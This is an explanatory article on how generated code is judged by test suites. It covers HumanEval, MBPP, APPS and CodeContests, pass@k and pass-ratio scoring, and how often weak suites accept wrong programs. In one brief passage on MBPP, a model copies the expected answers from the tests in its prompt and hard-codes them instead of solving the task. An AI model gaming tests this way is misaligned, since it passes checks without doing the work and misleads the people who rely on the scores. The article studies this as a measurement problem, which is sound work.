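# Test Suites for Judging Generated Code: How Tests Are Extended from a Reference Solution, and What Pass Ratios Measure

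## How a program is judged by running it

Code generation is the automatic writing of computer programs from a description of what they should do. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, do this by continuing a text. The user supplies an English description and perhaps the first line of a function, and the model writes the rest. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks. They need a way to tell correct programs from incorrect ones, and there are too many programs for people to read. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had their models write 200 programs for each of 164 tasks, or 32,800 programs for one measurement of one model.

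"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" judged each program by running it on a few inputs and checking whether the outputs were correct. This has since become the standard method. The paper also introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks. Much of the later work on test suites starts from HumanEval.

### Why resemblance is a poor measure

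Until then, the usual method was to compare texts. A benchmark came with one correct program per task, and a formula measured how closely the model's program resembled it. The best-known formula is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts the short runs of words or symbols that two texts share, and its scores range from 0 to 1.

*CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which BLEU scores a broken program far above a working one. The reference is a correct Python version of bubble sort, which sorts a list by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The broken copy differs only in having an equals sign where the reference has a greater-than sign. This is a syntax error, so the copy cannot run, but its BLEU score is 0.961. A rewrite with different variable names and a flag that stops the sort early once nothing is left to swap sorts 5, 3, 2, 1, 4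 correctly, but scores 0.204. CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares the structure of the two programs and the flow of data through them, does little better, with 0.884 for the broken copy and 0.265 for the rewrite.

Three hand-picked programs don't show how often this happens in practice, but Chen and colleagues had already looked at real output. They computed BLEU for every program their largest Codex model wrote for HumanEval and plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. This is expected because BLEU compares each program with a single reference solution, while there are endlessly many ways to write a program that does the same job. Chen and colleagues also argue for tests on the grounds that human developers mostly accept new code when it passes its tests.

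A proof that the program is right for every possible input would be better than any number of tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) call such a proof the ideal in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, but they considered a general verifier for arbitrary tasks too hard to build and worked on better tests instead.

### One run, step by step

In problem 58 of HumanEval, for example, the model receives the first line of a function, `common`, which takes two lists. It also receives a one-sentence description, "Return sorted unique common elements for two lists," and two worked examples. In one of them, the function is given 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2 and should return 2, 3. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, also includes a correct program and four tests, which the model doesn't see. The correct program compares every element of one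 list with every element of the other, collects the matches in a set (a Python container that keeps each value only once) and sorts them.

Each of the four tests is a *test case*, which consists of one input and its expected output. The four together are the *test suite* for the task. The correct program is the *reference solution*. Other names for it are "ground truth", "canonical solution" and "gold solution", which all suggest more certainty than is justified, because people only assume that a reference solution is correct.

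The runner, the program that does the judging, joins several pieces of text into one Python program and executes it. In the copy of HumanEval's runner on Hugging Face, the pieces are, in order, the problem statement with the function's first line, the model's output, the tests, and a line that applies the tests to the function.

Running code that nobody has read is risky because it may delete files or do worse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran everything in a *sandbox*, an environment from which a program cannot reach the rest of the machine. They used gVisor, software that imitates the host computer's resources so that the program never touches the real ones, and blocked most network traffic with firewall rules. The public runner has much less protection. It gives each program its own process and temporary folder and disables some destructive functions, but an adaptation on Hugging Face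 carries a warning that this guard is not a security sandbox. In the official release, OpenAI's *human eval*, the line that executes the program is commented out so that users have to read the warning before they can run anything.

Each run also has a time limit, because a faulty program may loop forever. Chen and colleagues allowed 3 seconds in their experiments on APPS, a larger collection of coding-contest problems. A related runner on Hugging Face waits one second beyond the limit, kills the process if it is still alive, and records "timed out" if no result has come back. A program that crashes its own process before reporting a result is therefore also recorded as timed out.

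If the program finishes, the tests compare its outputs with the expected ones. Problem 58's tests require the two lists to be strictly equal, so [3, 2] is wrong if the test expects [2, 3]. Fractions need a tolerance. Problem 2 asks for the part of a number after the decimal point, and two of its three tests accept any answer within a millionth of the expected value.

A program receives one verdict for the whole suite, either "passed", "timed out" or "failed", because the first failed comparison ends the run. A program that gets three of four test cases right receives the same "failed" as one that gets none right. Finding the share of correct answers requires running the test cases separately.

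Testers call whatever determines the correct output the *oracle*. It may be the reference solution, agreement among several programs, a special checking program or a proof. Problem 38, which asks the model to write the decoder for a simple scrambling of text, has no stored outputs. Its tests scramble 100 random strings and check that the decoder returns the originals. An oracle can be missing by mistake. The first two tests of problem 33 compare the output of the function under test with the output of `sort_third`, which is the same function the model has just written. Both sides of the comparison run the same code, so almost any program that runs and gives consistent answers will pass these two tests.

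### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A *wrong acceptance* occurs when an incorrect program passes the whole suite, and a *wrong rejection* occurs when a correct program fails at least one test. Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on what the author counts as a positive result. If passing is positive, a false positive is an incorrect program that passes. Liu and colleagues think of testing as a search for bugs, so they use "false positive" for a correct program that fails.

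Tests often reject programs wrongly because the task statement is unclear or incorrect. Liu and colleagues complain that many statements don't specify which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors, so a program based on a sensible reading can fail. Sometimes the statement contradicts the tests. The statement of HumanEval problem 47 gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20, but the test expects the correct value, 8.0, so a program that reproduced the example would fail.

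Tests can also require details that are not in the task description. In SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software projects, a repair must pass both the tests that failed before it and the tests that already passed. OpenAI found that these tests were "often overly specific" in this way.

Rejecting a program for exceeding the time limit is more debatable. Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level problems in APPS when it had 1,000 attempts at each. The figure rises to 7.94% if programs that never gave a wrong answer but ran out of time on some test are also counted. Whether those slow programs are correct depends on whether speed was part of the task, as it is in a programming contest. In many other settings, a slow answer would be acceptable.

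Adding tests helps only against wrong acceptances, because another test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. A longer suite will catch more bad programs, but it will also reject good ones if some of its expected outputs are wrong or if it uses inputs that the task does not allow.

### A wrong program that passes

Liu and colleagues show a program that ChatGPT wrote for problem 58. It finds the common elements and sorts them, but then returns the sorted list as a set, and Python sets do not preserve order. The reference solution does the same two steps but sorts last. ChatGPT's program is wrong, but it passes all four original tests.

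The reason is how CPython, the standard implementation of Python, stores a set. A set is a table of numbered slots, initially eight. According to Hettinger's *set object implementation*, CPython's source code for sets, an element goes into the slot given by its hash modulo the table size, which here is the remainder after dividing the hash by eight. The hash is a number that Python computes from the element, and for small integers other than −1 it is the integer itself. Python reads the slots in order from 0, so 2 and 3, stored in slots 2 and 3, come out in that order even if 3 was added first.

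The four original tests of problem 58 look like this:

| First list | Second list | Expected output | Slots | Order read from the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5 | 5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121 | 1, 5, 653 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 5, 653 |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | none | empty |

Dividing 653 by 8 leaves a remainder of 5, but the number 5 already occupies slot 5. When such a collision occurs, CPython multiplies the slot number by 5, adds 1, and adds the hash after dropping its last five binary digits. Dropping those digits from 653 leaves 20, so the total is 46, and 46 modulo 8 is 6. Because slot 6 comes after slot 5, this test also comes out in order, though with a different large number it might not have.

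The suite nearly caught the mistake. The number 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of everything else, and it appears in three of the four tests, but only in the first list, so it is never a common element. If the second list in the second test had also contained an 8, the program would have returned 8, 2, 3 and failed, and testers would say the test *killed* it. The smallest such example has only 1 and 8 in common, which the program returns as 8, 1. The first two tests repeat the worked examples from the statement, so the suite adds only two cases to what the model has already been shown, and in one of them the answer is an empty list.

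Python does not guarantee the order of a set's elements. On Python's issue tracker, josh.r (2019) explained that sets of small integers often look sorted because of the integers' hashes, but that a set of −5, −1, 13 and 17 prints as 17, −5, 13, −1. Other versions of CPython, or other implementations of Python, could easily produce different orders, so the same program might fail the original tests on another machine.

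The same thing can also happen in problem 34, which asks for the sorted unique elements of a single list. Like problem 58, it has one test that repeats the example in the statement. A program that only converts the list to a set and back, without sorting, would pass this test in CPython. The set's table grows to 32 slots when the fifth distinct value is added, and the six distinct values 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 123 end up in slots 0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 27. CPython reads the slots in order, so the values come out sorted.

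Liu and colleagues showed that ChatGPT's program was wrong by running it on further inputs. Doing the same for every task in a benchmark requires additional valid inputs, preferably including awkward ones such as 1 and 8, and an oracle to supply the right output for each. The score also depends on which measure is reported. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes every test, so ChatGPT's program gets no credit for problem 58 if it fails one test. Under the pass ratio, which is the share of test cases that a program passes, it would still get credit for every pair of lists whose common elements happen to come out in order.

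## 2021 and 2022: small suites and two ways to score them

ChatGPT's program for problem 58 passed because the suite had only four tests, which was normal at the time. HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, all from 2021, became common benchmarks for generated code. They averaged about 8, 3 and 21 tests per task, respectively. Researchers also disagreed about how to score a program that passes only some of its tests.

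### The suites as first published

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task. Chen and colleagues wrote its tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which contains answers to many published exercises. They mention more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 tasks. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked crowdworkers who knew basic Python to write a short problem statement, a reference solution and exactly three tests for each task. The model's prompt includes all three tests.

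In rare cases, a model copied the answers from the tests in its prompt. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, .... The tests check that the function returns True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Austin and colleagues don't think this was widespread, since their largest model still solved 55.2% of the tasks when the prompt showed one test, compared with 58.4% when it showed all three.

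A more ordinary problem was that three tests often did not cover the difficult part of a task. Task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its tests use "hello" with the letter l, "abcda" with a, and "PHP" with P, so the character always occurs exactly twice. Every program that the best model wrote for this task deleted all occurrences of the character and still passed.

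To estimate how common this was, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. At least one of the model's programs passed the original tests on 33 of them, and at least one also passed the harder tests on 29. They concluded that roughly 12% of what they had counted as solutions would fail harder tests. The estimate rests on a difference of four tasks. It also counts a task as solved if any one of the model's 80 programs passes, so the share of individual programs that pass wrongly could well be higher.

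Some of MBPP's tests also rejected correct programs. Austin and colleagues checked and edited part of the dataset by hand, then compared 100 tasks before and after. They had changed the wording of 56 tasks and the tests of 30. Some tests had compared fractions for exact equality or required a fixed order where order didn't matter. The largest model solved 63% of the tasks before editing and 79% after.

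APPS is much larger. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 tasks and 131,777 tests collected from contest and practice sites. The tasks are split evenly between training and testing models. The 5,000 tasks in the test split have an average of 21.2 tests each. Of these tasks, 1,000 are introductory, 3,000 are at job-interview level and 1,000 are at competition level.

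Many tasks have far fewer tests than that average. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand for wrong acceptances, and the totals in their error calculation imply that 890 tasks have only two tests and another 765 have three, together a third of the test split. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which presents a system for programming contests, adds that even a long suite may contain tests of similar cases.

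### Mean or product

A program gets a 1 for each test case it passes and a 0 for each one it fails. The mean of these numbers is its pass ratio for the task. Their product is 1 if the program passed everything and 0 if it failed anything. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged both over all tasks and called the results "test case average" and "strict accuracy". If there are m tasks, and the program for task i passes pᵢ of its tᵢ test cases, then:

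test case average = (p₁/t₁ + p₂/t₂ + … + pₘ/tₘ) / m

strict accuracy = (number of tasks for which pᵢ = tᵢ) / m

When the model writes one program per task, strict accuracy is the same thing as pass@1.

*NAPS* (Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin, 2018), which introduced a dataset of contest problems restated in plainer language, had already used a form of partial credit. It counted the programs that passed all the tests and, separately, those that passed at least half. Its best model scored 8.8% on the first measure and 11.2% on the second.

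The test case average gives every task the same weight, however many tests it has. Passing one test by luck adds half a point on a task with two tests and a hundredth of a point on a task with a hundred. The average is therefore not the share of all test cases that a model passes, although people often describe it that way. A model that passes both tests of one task and none of the 98 tests of another has a test case average of 50%, but has passed 2 of 100 tests.

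A solved task adds a full point to both sums, so the test case average can never be lower than strict accuracy. The gap between them, which can be very wide, consists entirely of credit for programs that failed at least one test. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with ten tests each. A model that solves five tasks and fails every test of the other five scores 0.5 on both measures. A model that passes nine of the ten tests on every task has a test case average of 0.9 and a strict accuracy of 0. Somebody who wants to run the code without reading it should prefer the first model, because the second never produces a program that passes all its tests.

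Adding tests can raise or lower the pass ratio, but it can never raise strict accuracy. In MBPP's Task 11, a program that deletes every occurrence of the given character has a pass ratio of 1 on the original three tests. Austin and colleagues' harder tests for this task use the string "hellolloll" and an empty string. The program fails the first and passes the second, so adding both lowers its pass ratio to 0.8 and its strict score to 0. Another 95 tests in which the character occurs twice would raise the incorrect program's pass ratio to 0.99.

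### Several attempts per task

A model that fails once may succeed on another attempt, because its output is partly random. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) studied this in *SPoC*, which translated pseudocode, an informal description of a program's steps, into code. The single most likely translation was correct for 25.6% of programs, and a search that compiled up to 100 candidates found a correct one for 44.7%.

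Chen and colleagues took the measure pass@k from this work. In its original form, the model writes k programs per task, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes every test. The result depends heavily on luck, so Chen and colleagues had the model write a larger number of programs, n, and counted the number that passed, c. They then calculated the chance that a random selection of k programs from these n would include at least one that passed:

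pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. The benchmark's score is the mean of this value over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the chance of picking a failure is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures and 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs. The chance of choosing only failures is 21/252, or 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.917.

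When n = 200, the numbers of combinations are enormous, so in practice a program multiplies small factors instead. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey of code generation, writes the chance of choosing only failures as a product of terms 1 − k/i, with i running from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, i takes the values 8, 9 and 10, and the product 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 is again 0.083.

Pass@5 is calculated by drawing five programs without putting any back. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, the chance of drawing only failures shrinks with each draw, from 7/10 to 6/9, then 5/8, and so on. The simpler formula, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, keeps the chance of a failure at 7/10 because it assumes that each program goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so the same failure could come up several times.

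The simple formula would be correct if 30% were the model's true success rate, but 30% is only an estimate from ten programs, and the errors in such estimates don't cancel out. For example, suppose a model with a true success rate of one half, and so a true pass@2 of 0.75, writes two programs. It gets none right a quarter of the time, one right half of the time, and both right a quarter of the time. The simple formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, the true value. They found that the simple formula's shortfall shrinks as n grows but doesn't quite vanish even when n is more than five times k. A researcher using the simple formula could therefore make a model look better just by generating more programs.

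Pass@k rises steeply with k. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval and a pass@100 of 72.3%. Few users would see the higher success rate, because it assumes that somebody runs the tests and picks out a program that passes. Codex-S, a version with extra training on standalone functions, produced at least one passing program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues chose a program without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it passed for 44.5%. A large k also makes a weak suite less reliable, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

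### Why the chances don't multiply

Strict accuracy can seem unfair to programs with long test suites. If a program has a 99% chance of passing each test, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 90% chance of passing all 10 tests in a short suite but only about a 37% chance of passing all 100 in a long one (0.99^100).

Real test outcomes aren't independent, because all the tests run the same program. A program with a syntax error fails every test. One that mishandles only empty lists fails exactly the tests that contain an empty list, and adding a hundred tests without one wouldn't catch the bug.

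The results on APPS fit this. GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), had a test case average of 14.68% on the introductory tasks. If it had that chance of passing each test independently, it would pass two tests in a row about 2.2% of the time and 21 tests almost never, but it solved 3.9% of the tasks. The passes come in clusters, partly because some tasks are much easier than others.

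Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, examined the overlap between tests more directly. For each of their contest problems, they made a table with a row for every wrong program and a column for every test, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In one small example, every program that fails test 1 or test 2 also fails test 3, so the results of test 3 can be worked out from the other two. The table's rank is the number of columns that cannot be worked out from others in this way. It was below 20 for most problems and close to 30 for a few. Rank cannot exceed the number of tests, so the low figures may partly reflect short suites. Luo and colleagues also noticed many wrong programs that passed little more than the public examples and failed nearly all the hidden tests.

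For this reason, one score cannot be converted into the other. With 100 tests per task, a model with a test case average of 0.99 could have a strict accuracy of 0.99, if it passed every test on 99% of the tasks and none on the rest, or of 0, if every program failed one test. The 37% calculated above is one possibility in between.

### Credit for guessing

An incorrect program can also earn points without attempting to solve the task. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some APPS tasks accept only YES or NO as an answer. A program that always prints YES gets half the credit if half of the expected outputs are YES. Its strict score is 0 unless all of them are YES, which may be the case when a task has only two tests.

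The only interview-level task that GPT-3 solved in their experiments is similar. Two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, take turns subtracting numbers from a starting number, and the program must name the winner. The correct program prints "Mahmoud" if the starting number is even and "Ehab" if it is odd. A program that always printed "Mahmoud" would be right for every even number. Similarly, a function that always returns False passes two of the three tests for MBPP's Woodall task.

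A partial pass means more when the range of possible outputs is large. *Ain't Nobody Got Time For Coding* (2018), which presents a system that writes programs from English descriptions, reports that many programs that failed at least one test still passed at least half of their tests. The paper takes this as a sign that they contained useful code, because the chance of passing a test by accident was tiny. This argument is sound when the expected output is a particular number or list, but not when it is YES or NO. An average over a whole benchmark mixes both kinds of task, so it isn't enough to determine how much of the score comes from guessing.

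### Two rankings of the same models

Hendrycks and colleagues published both scores for four models. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on the APPS training tasks but gave GPT-3 only two worked examples in its prompt. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Interview: average | Interview: strict | Competition: average | Competition: strict | All tasks: average | All tasks: strict |
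|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 6.93 | 0.33 | 4.37 | 0.00 | 6.16 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 9.11 | 0.70 | 5.05 | 0.00 | 7.96 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.85 | 0.57 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 10.15 | 1.12 |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

GPT-Neo passed 10.15% of test cases on average but solved only 1.12% of the tasks, or 56 out of 5,000. Almost nine tenths of its test case average came from programs that failed at least one test. The abstract of the APPS paper gives a more favourable figure, saying that GPT-Neo can pass approximately 20% of the test cases of introductory problems, but this is the result for the best of five attempts.

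On the interview tasks, the ranking depends on which score is used. GPT-Neo leads the larger of the two GPT-2 models on test case average but trails it on strict accuracy. Of the 3,000 tasks, GPT-Neo solved 17 and that GPT-2 model solved 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same thing happened a year later with stronger models. Hao, Li and colleagues (2022) took the 175 Java tasks in *AixBench* from comments in open-source code because they wanted everyday work instead of contest puzzles. Most of them worked at the company aiXcoder, and they compared its model, aiXcoder XL, with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a version of Codex. aiXcoder XL was ahead on pass@1, by 49.14% to 46.29% (86 tasks to 81), but behind on AvgPassRatio, their name for the test case average, by 68.68% to 69.55%.

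In the published totals, the programs that failed had an average pass ratio of 0.38 for aiXcoder XL and 0.43 for Copilot. Copilot solved fewer tasks but got more partial credit on those it didn't solve. The differences are again small, since five tasks out of 175 is within chance and the gap in pass ratio is worth about one and a half tasks. Hao and colleagues also concluded that the two systems performed similarly. Human graders rated a separate set of 161 tasks on a four-point scale and gave almost equal marks for correctness, 2.95 for aiXcoder XL and 2.99 for Copilot.

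### The dispute over partial credit

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the test case average because they feared that strict accuracy "may currently obscure model improvements". In their competition results, for example, all four models have a strict accuracy of zero, and only the average separates them. They suggested that later researchers might use strict accuracy alone once models were good enough.

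Chen and colleagues rejected the average from the start. In their view, APPS reported it only to reduce variance, the random scatter that makes a comparison of 17 tasks with 21 so uninformative. They reduced the scatter instead by generating many more programs and applying the strict rule to each. On the competition tasks of APPS, Codex had a pass@1 of 0.02%, or one correct program in 5,000. One program per task would be too few to measure such a rate. Its pass@1000 was 3.23%, so progress can show up under the strict rule if there are enough attempts.

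Generating many programs per task is the better solution where people can afford it, because it reduces the noise without changing what counts as success. But Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-3 once on each of the 5,000 test tasks at about $500, and 200 programs per task would have cost $100,000 at the same price. The test case average gets more information from a single program, though some of it reflects lucky guesses.

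Hao and colleagues preferred the average for a different reason, which would apply even to strong models. They wanted to measure how much the code helps a developer, and argued that a program passing 90% of its tests is already good enough to be useful, though they offered this as an intuition and did not test it. To their credit, they preferred this measure even though their own product came second on it.

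Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, supplied some evidence a few months later. They asked 49 professional programmers to rate generated solutions to HumanEval tasks, and kept the ratings of 46. The programmers rated 75 of the 77 programs that passed their tests as at least "somewhat useful", along with 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One function that counts even and odd digits failed its tests, but programmers found it useful because they could fix it by taking the absolute value of the input. The mistake affects only negative numbers, so the function would have earned partial credit for the other inputs.

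The study supports Hao and colleagues only on the point that failing programs can be valuable. It doesn't show that the pass ratio identifies the valuable ones, because Dibia and colleagues recorded only whether a program passed or failed the whole suite. They also deliberately chose many tasks where the test result disagreed with the program's textual similarity to the reference solution, so the 42% isn't an estimate for ordinary output. The programmers' ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with the effort they expected a repair to take (1 would be perfect agreement).

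The pass ratio is a poor guide to that effort. Hendrycks and colleagues show a short GPT-3 program that they consider reasonable except for the formatting of one if-else block. The error stops the program from running, so it would fail every test, but a programmer could fix it in seconds. A program that always prints YES may pass half the tests and save nobody any work. Dibia and colleagues gave partial credit differently. They added the pass-or-fail result to a score for textual similarity to a reference solution, and capped the sum at 1. This combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with the programmers' ratings, compared with 0.61 or 0.62 for the test result alone. Similarity to a reference solution is a poor test of correctness, but it may still help estimate how much editing a program needs.

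By the end of 2022, the strict rule was the usual choice. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* adopted pass@k as its main measure, arguing that running the tests gives a "completely precise evaluation of code accuracy". That claim is too strong, because pass@k is only as precise as the tests behind it, and it counts incorrect programs like those for MBPP's Task 11 as correct.

The average also remained in use, and researchers later used the pass ratio as a reward in training. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for writing code that fits into an existing software project, still reports both scores and traces them to APPS, but it gives a different reason for reporting the average. It argues that each test exercises a different way of using the code, so a program that passes half of them may have half of its functions working, whereas APPS argued that the strict score was too low to be informative.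 ReCUBE has a stronger case for partial credit than APPS had, because twenty tests for an APPS problem usually check the same thing with different numbers.

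## 2022: CodeContests and tests accepted only when many solutions agree

Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 MBPP tasks by hand, but doing this for thousands of contest problems would take far too long. A team at DeepMind generated such tests automatically and described the method in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. Their system, AlphaCode, writes up to a million programs for a contest problem and submits at most ten. To train and evaluate it, the team built CodeContests, a dataset of 13,610 problems. They set aside 117 of these for comparing versions of the system during development (validation) and 165 for the final test.

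Each problem comes with programs that people submitted to contest sites, labelled as correct or incorrect. Validation problems have about 500 of these each on average, and roughly half are correct. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so the team could collect only the shorter ones, about 14 per validation problem. But the correct submissions had passed the complete Codeforces suite, including the long tests, so running them on any new input would give a fairly trustworthy output.

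### How one input becomes many

The team created new test inputs by making small random changes to existing ones, which testers call *input mutation*. They flipped bits, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it as a test case only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected output.

They repeated this for each problem until they had 200 new tests or had used 10 hours of processor time. For 6.3% of problems, they fell short of 200 because the input format was too complex. That figure can only describe the validation and test problems, which averaged 190 or more generated tests, because the training problems averaged 79.

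Finally, the team filtered the validation and test problems, keeping only those with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs among those tests. This rules out problems that a program could solve by always printing YES. The filter is weak, since a suite would pass it even if the expected output were YES on 199 tests and NO on only one.

### What agreement catches and what it throws away

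One of the validation problems gives a prime number P and asks for two numbers a and b, with 2 ≤ a < b ≤ P, such that P leaves the same remainder when divided by either. AlphaCode wrote two kinds of program for it. One always prints 2 and P − 1, which works for every odd P above 3 because both remainders are 1. The other tries 2 and P − 1, then 3 and P − 2, and so on, and prints the first pair that works. For every prime the task allows, both kinds print 2 and P − 1.

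Suppose a mutation raises P from 7 to 8, which isn't prime. The first program prints 2 and 7, which is wrong because the remainders are 0 and 1. The second prints 3 and 6, which both leave 2. The programs disagree, so the rule would correctly discard the input. But if the mutation raises P to 9, which also isn't prime, both programs print 2 and 8, and the rule could keep the input. Agreement is only indirect evidence that the task allows an input, because the procedure never compares the input with the task statement. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found that about a third of the generated tests broke their task's input rules.

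Requiring many solutions to agree protects against mistakes much better than relying on a single reference solution. Suppose each accepted solution has a 5% chance of mishandling an unusual input, independently of the others. With a single reference solution, 5% of the tests built on such inputs would have a wrong expected output, but the chance that 30 solutions all make the same mistake is practically zero.

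However, the rule would discard about 79% of these inputs (1 − 0.95³⁰), because at least one of the 30 solutions would fail on them. These inputs are the most useful ones in a suite, because they are difficult enough that even programs Codeforces accepted can fail on them. In reality, the mistakes aren't independent, because programmers often overlook the same things. The rule would therefore discard fewer inputs, but it would sometimes record a wrong output because all 30 solutions made the same mistake.

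The rule also discards good inputs when a task has several right answers. For P = 7, the pairs 2 and 3, 2 and 6, and 3 and 6 are all correct. If 29 solutions print 2 and 6 and one prints 2 and 3, the rule discards the input. Only P = 5 has a single right answer, so a test with a larger prime is kept only if all 30 solutions print the same pair.

The AlphaCode team used the human solutions to estimate how common such tasks are. They assumed that a task had several right answers if, for some test, the correct solutions gave at least five different outputs, or two outputs that each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of the validation problems met this condition. The team still judged these problems against the one output that most human solutions gave, so a program that printed 2 and 3 for P = 7 could fail. They had considered accepting any output that a human solution gave, but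 this let through significantly more wrong programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 test problems, some of the dataset's own "correct" solutions failed the tests.

### Fifty accepted programs per dataset

The AlphaCode team measured wrong acceptances using a version of AlphaCode with one billion parameters. For each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems that the model had solved according to the tests, and examined one accepted program for each problem by hand. They recorded whether the program was wrong, or correct but too slow for the contest's limits. "CodeContests raw" is the dataset without generated tests and without the filter.

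| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs written per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

HumanEval has no figure for slow programs because most of its tasks set no time limit.

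The rate fell from 62% to 4%, or from 31 wrong programs to 2 in samples of 50. With samples this small, the true rate for the finished dataset could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, but chance can't explain a difference this large. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new tests, because the filter also removed the problems with the weakest suites. The audit covers only programs that the tests accepted, so it doesn't measure how often the tests rejected correct programs.

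If anything, the comparison between datasets is unfair to CodeContests, because a model that writes a million programs per problem has far more chances to pass by luck than one that writes 200. The problems in APPS and HumanEval are also less complex, as the team points out.

### Correct but too slow

Far fewer wrong programs passed the extended tests, but many that passed were still too slow. Of 50 accepted programs from the raw dataset, 31 were wrong, 13 were correct but too slow, and 6 were correct and fast enough. Of 50 accepted programs from the finished dataset, 2 were wrong, 21 were correct but too slow, and 27 were correct and fast enough, so a contest would have rejected 23 of them.

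The likely reason is the length of the inputs. In a Codeforces problem called Backspace, a program receives two strings of up to 100,000 characters each and has two seconds to decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. A slow program that compares every character of one string with every character of the other makes 40,000 comparisons for two strings of 200 characters, which takes a small fraction of a second, but it would make 10 billion for two strings of the maximum length.

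Codeforces doesn't show tests with such long strings in full. Mutation doesn't replace them, because flipping a bit or swapping two letters barely changes an input's length. Problems that take a single number are an exception, since one billion fits in ten characters, and increasing the number can turn a quick test into a demanding one.

One of AlphaCode's largest models solved 34.2% of the validation problems with ten submissions each. If 46% of those successes were wrong or too slow, the real figure would be about 18%. That is a rough lower estimate, because the audit used a smaller model and checked only one program per problem, and another accepted program might have been correct and fast enough. The team acknowledged these weaknesses and also submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces, where the full tests and time limits apply. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023)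 says the original AlphaCode solved 25% of the problems it was tested on there, again with up to ten submissions. The problems were different, so the gap between 34.2% and 25% is only weak evidence that the validation score was too high. For AlphaCode 2, the company used a new version of CodeContests with "manually-curated tests on the validation set".

### Below 1% or 60%

Hendrycks and colleagues had also checked APPS for wrong acceptances a year earlier and put the rate below 1%. The AlphaCode team put it at 60%. The two figures differ mainly because they use different denominators.

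Hendrycks and colleagues read GPT-Neo's programs for every task that it had passed and that had only two or three tests. They counted every program that failed the tests as incorrect, because they assumed that tests from websites with many users never rejected a correct program.

| | Tasks with two tests | Tasks with three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 890 | 765 |
| Programs accepted | 12 | 6 |
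| Accepted but wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Share of all incorrect programs | 8/886 = 0.9% | 1/760 = 0.1% |
| Share of all accepted programs | 8/12 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |

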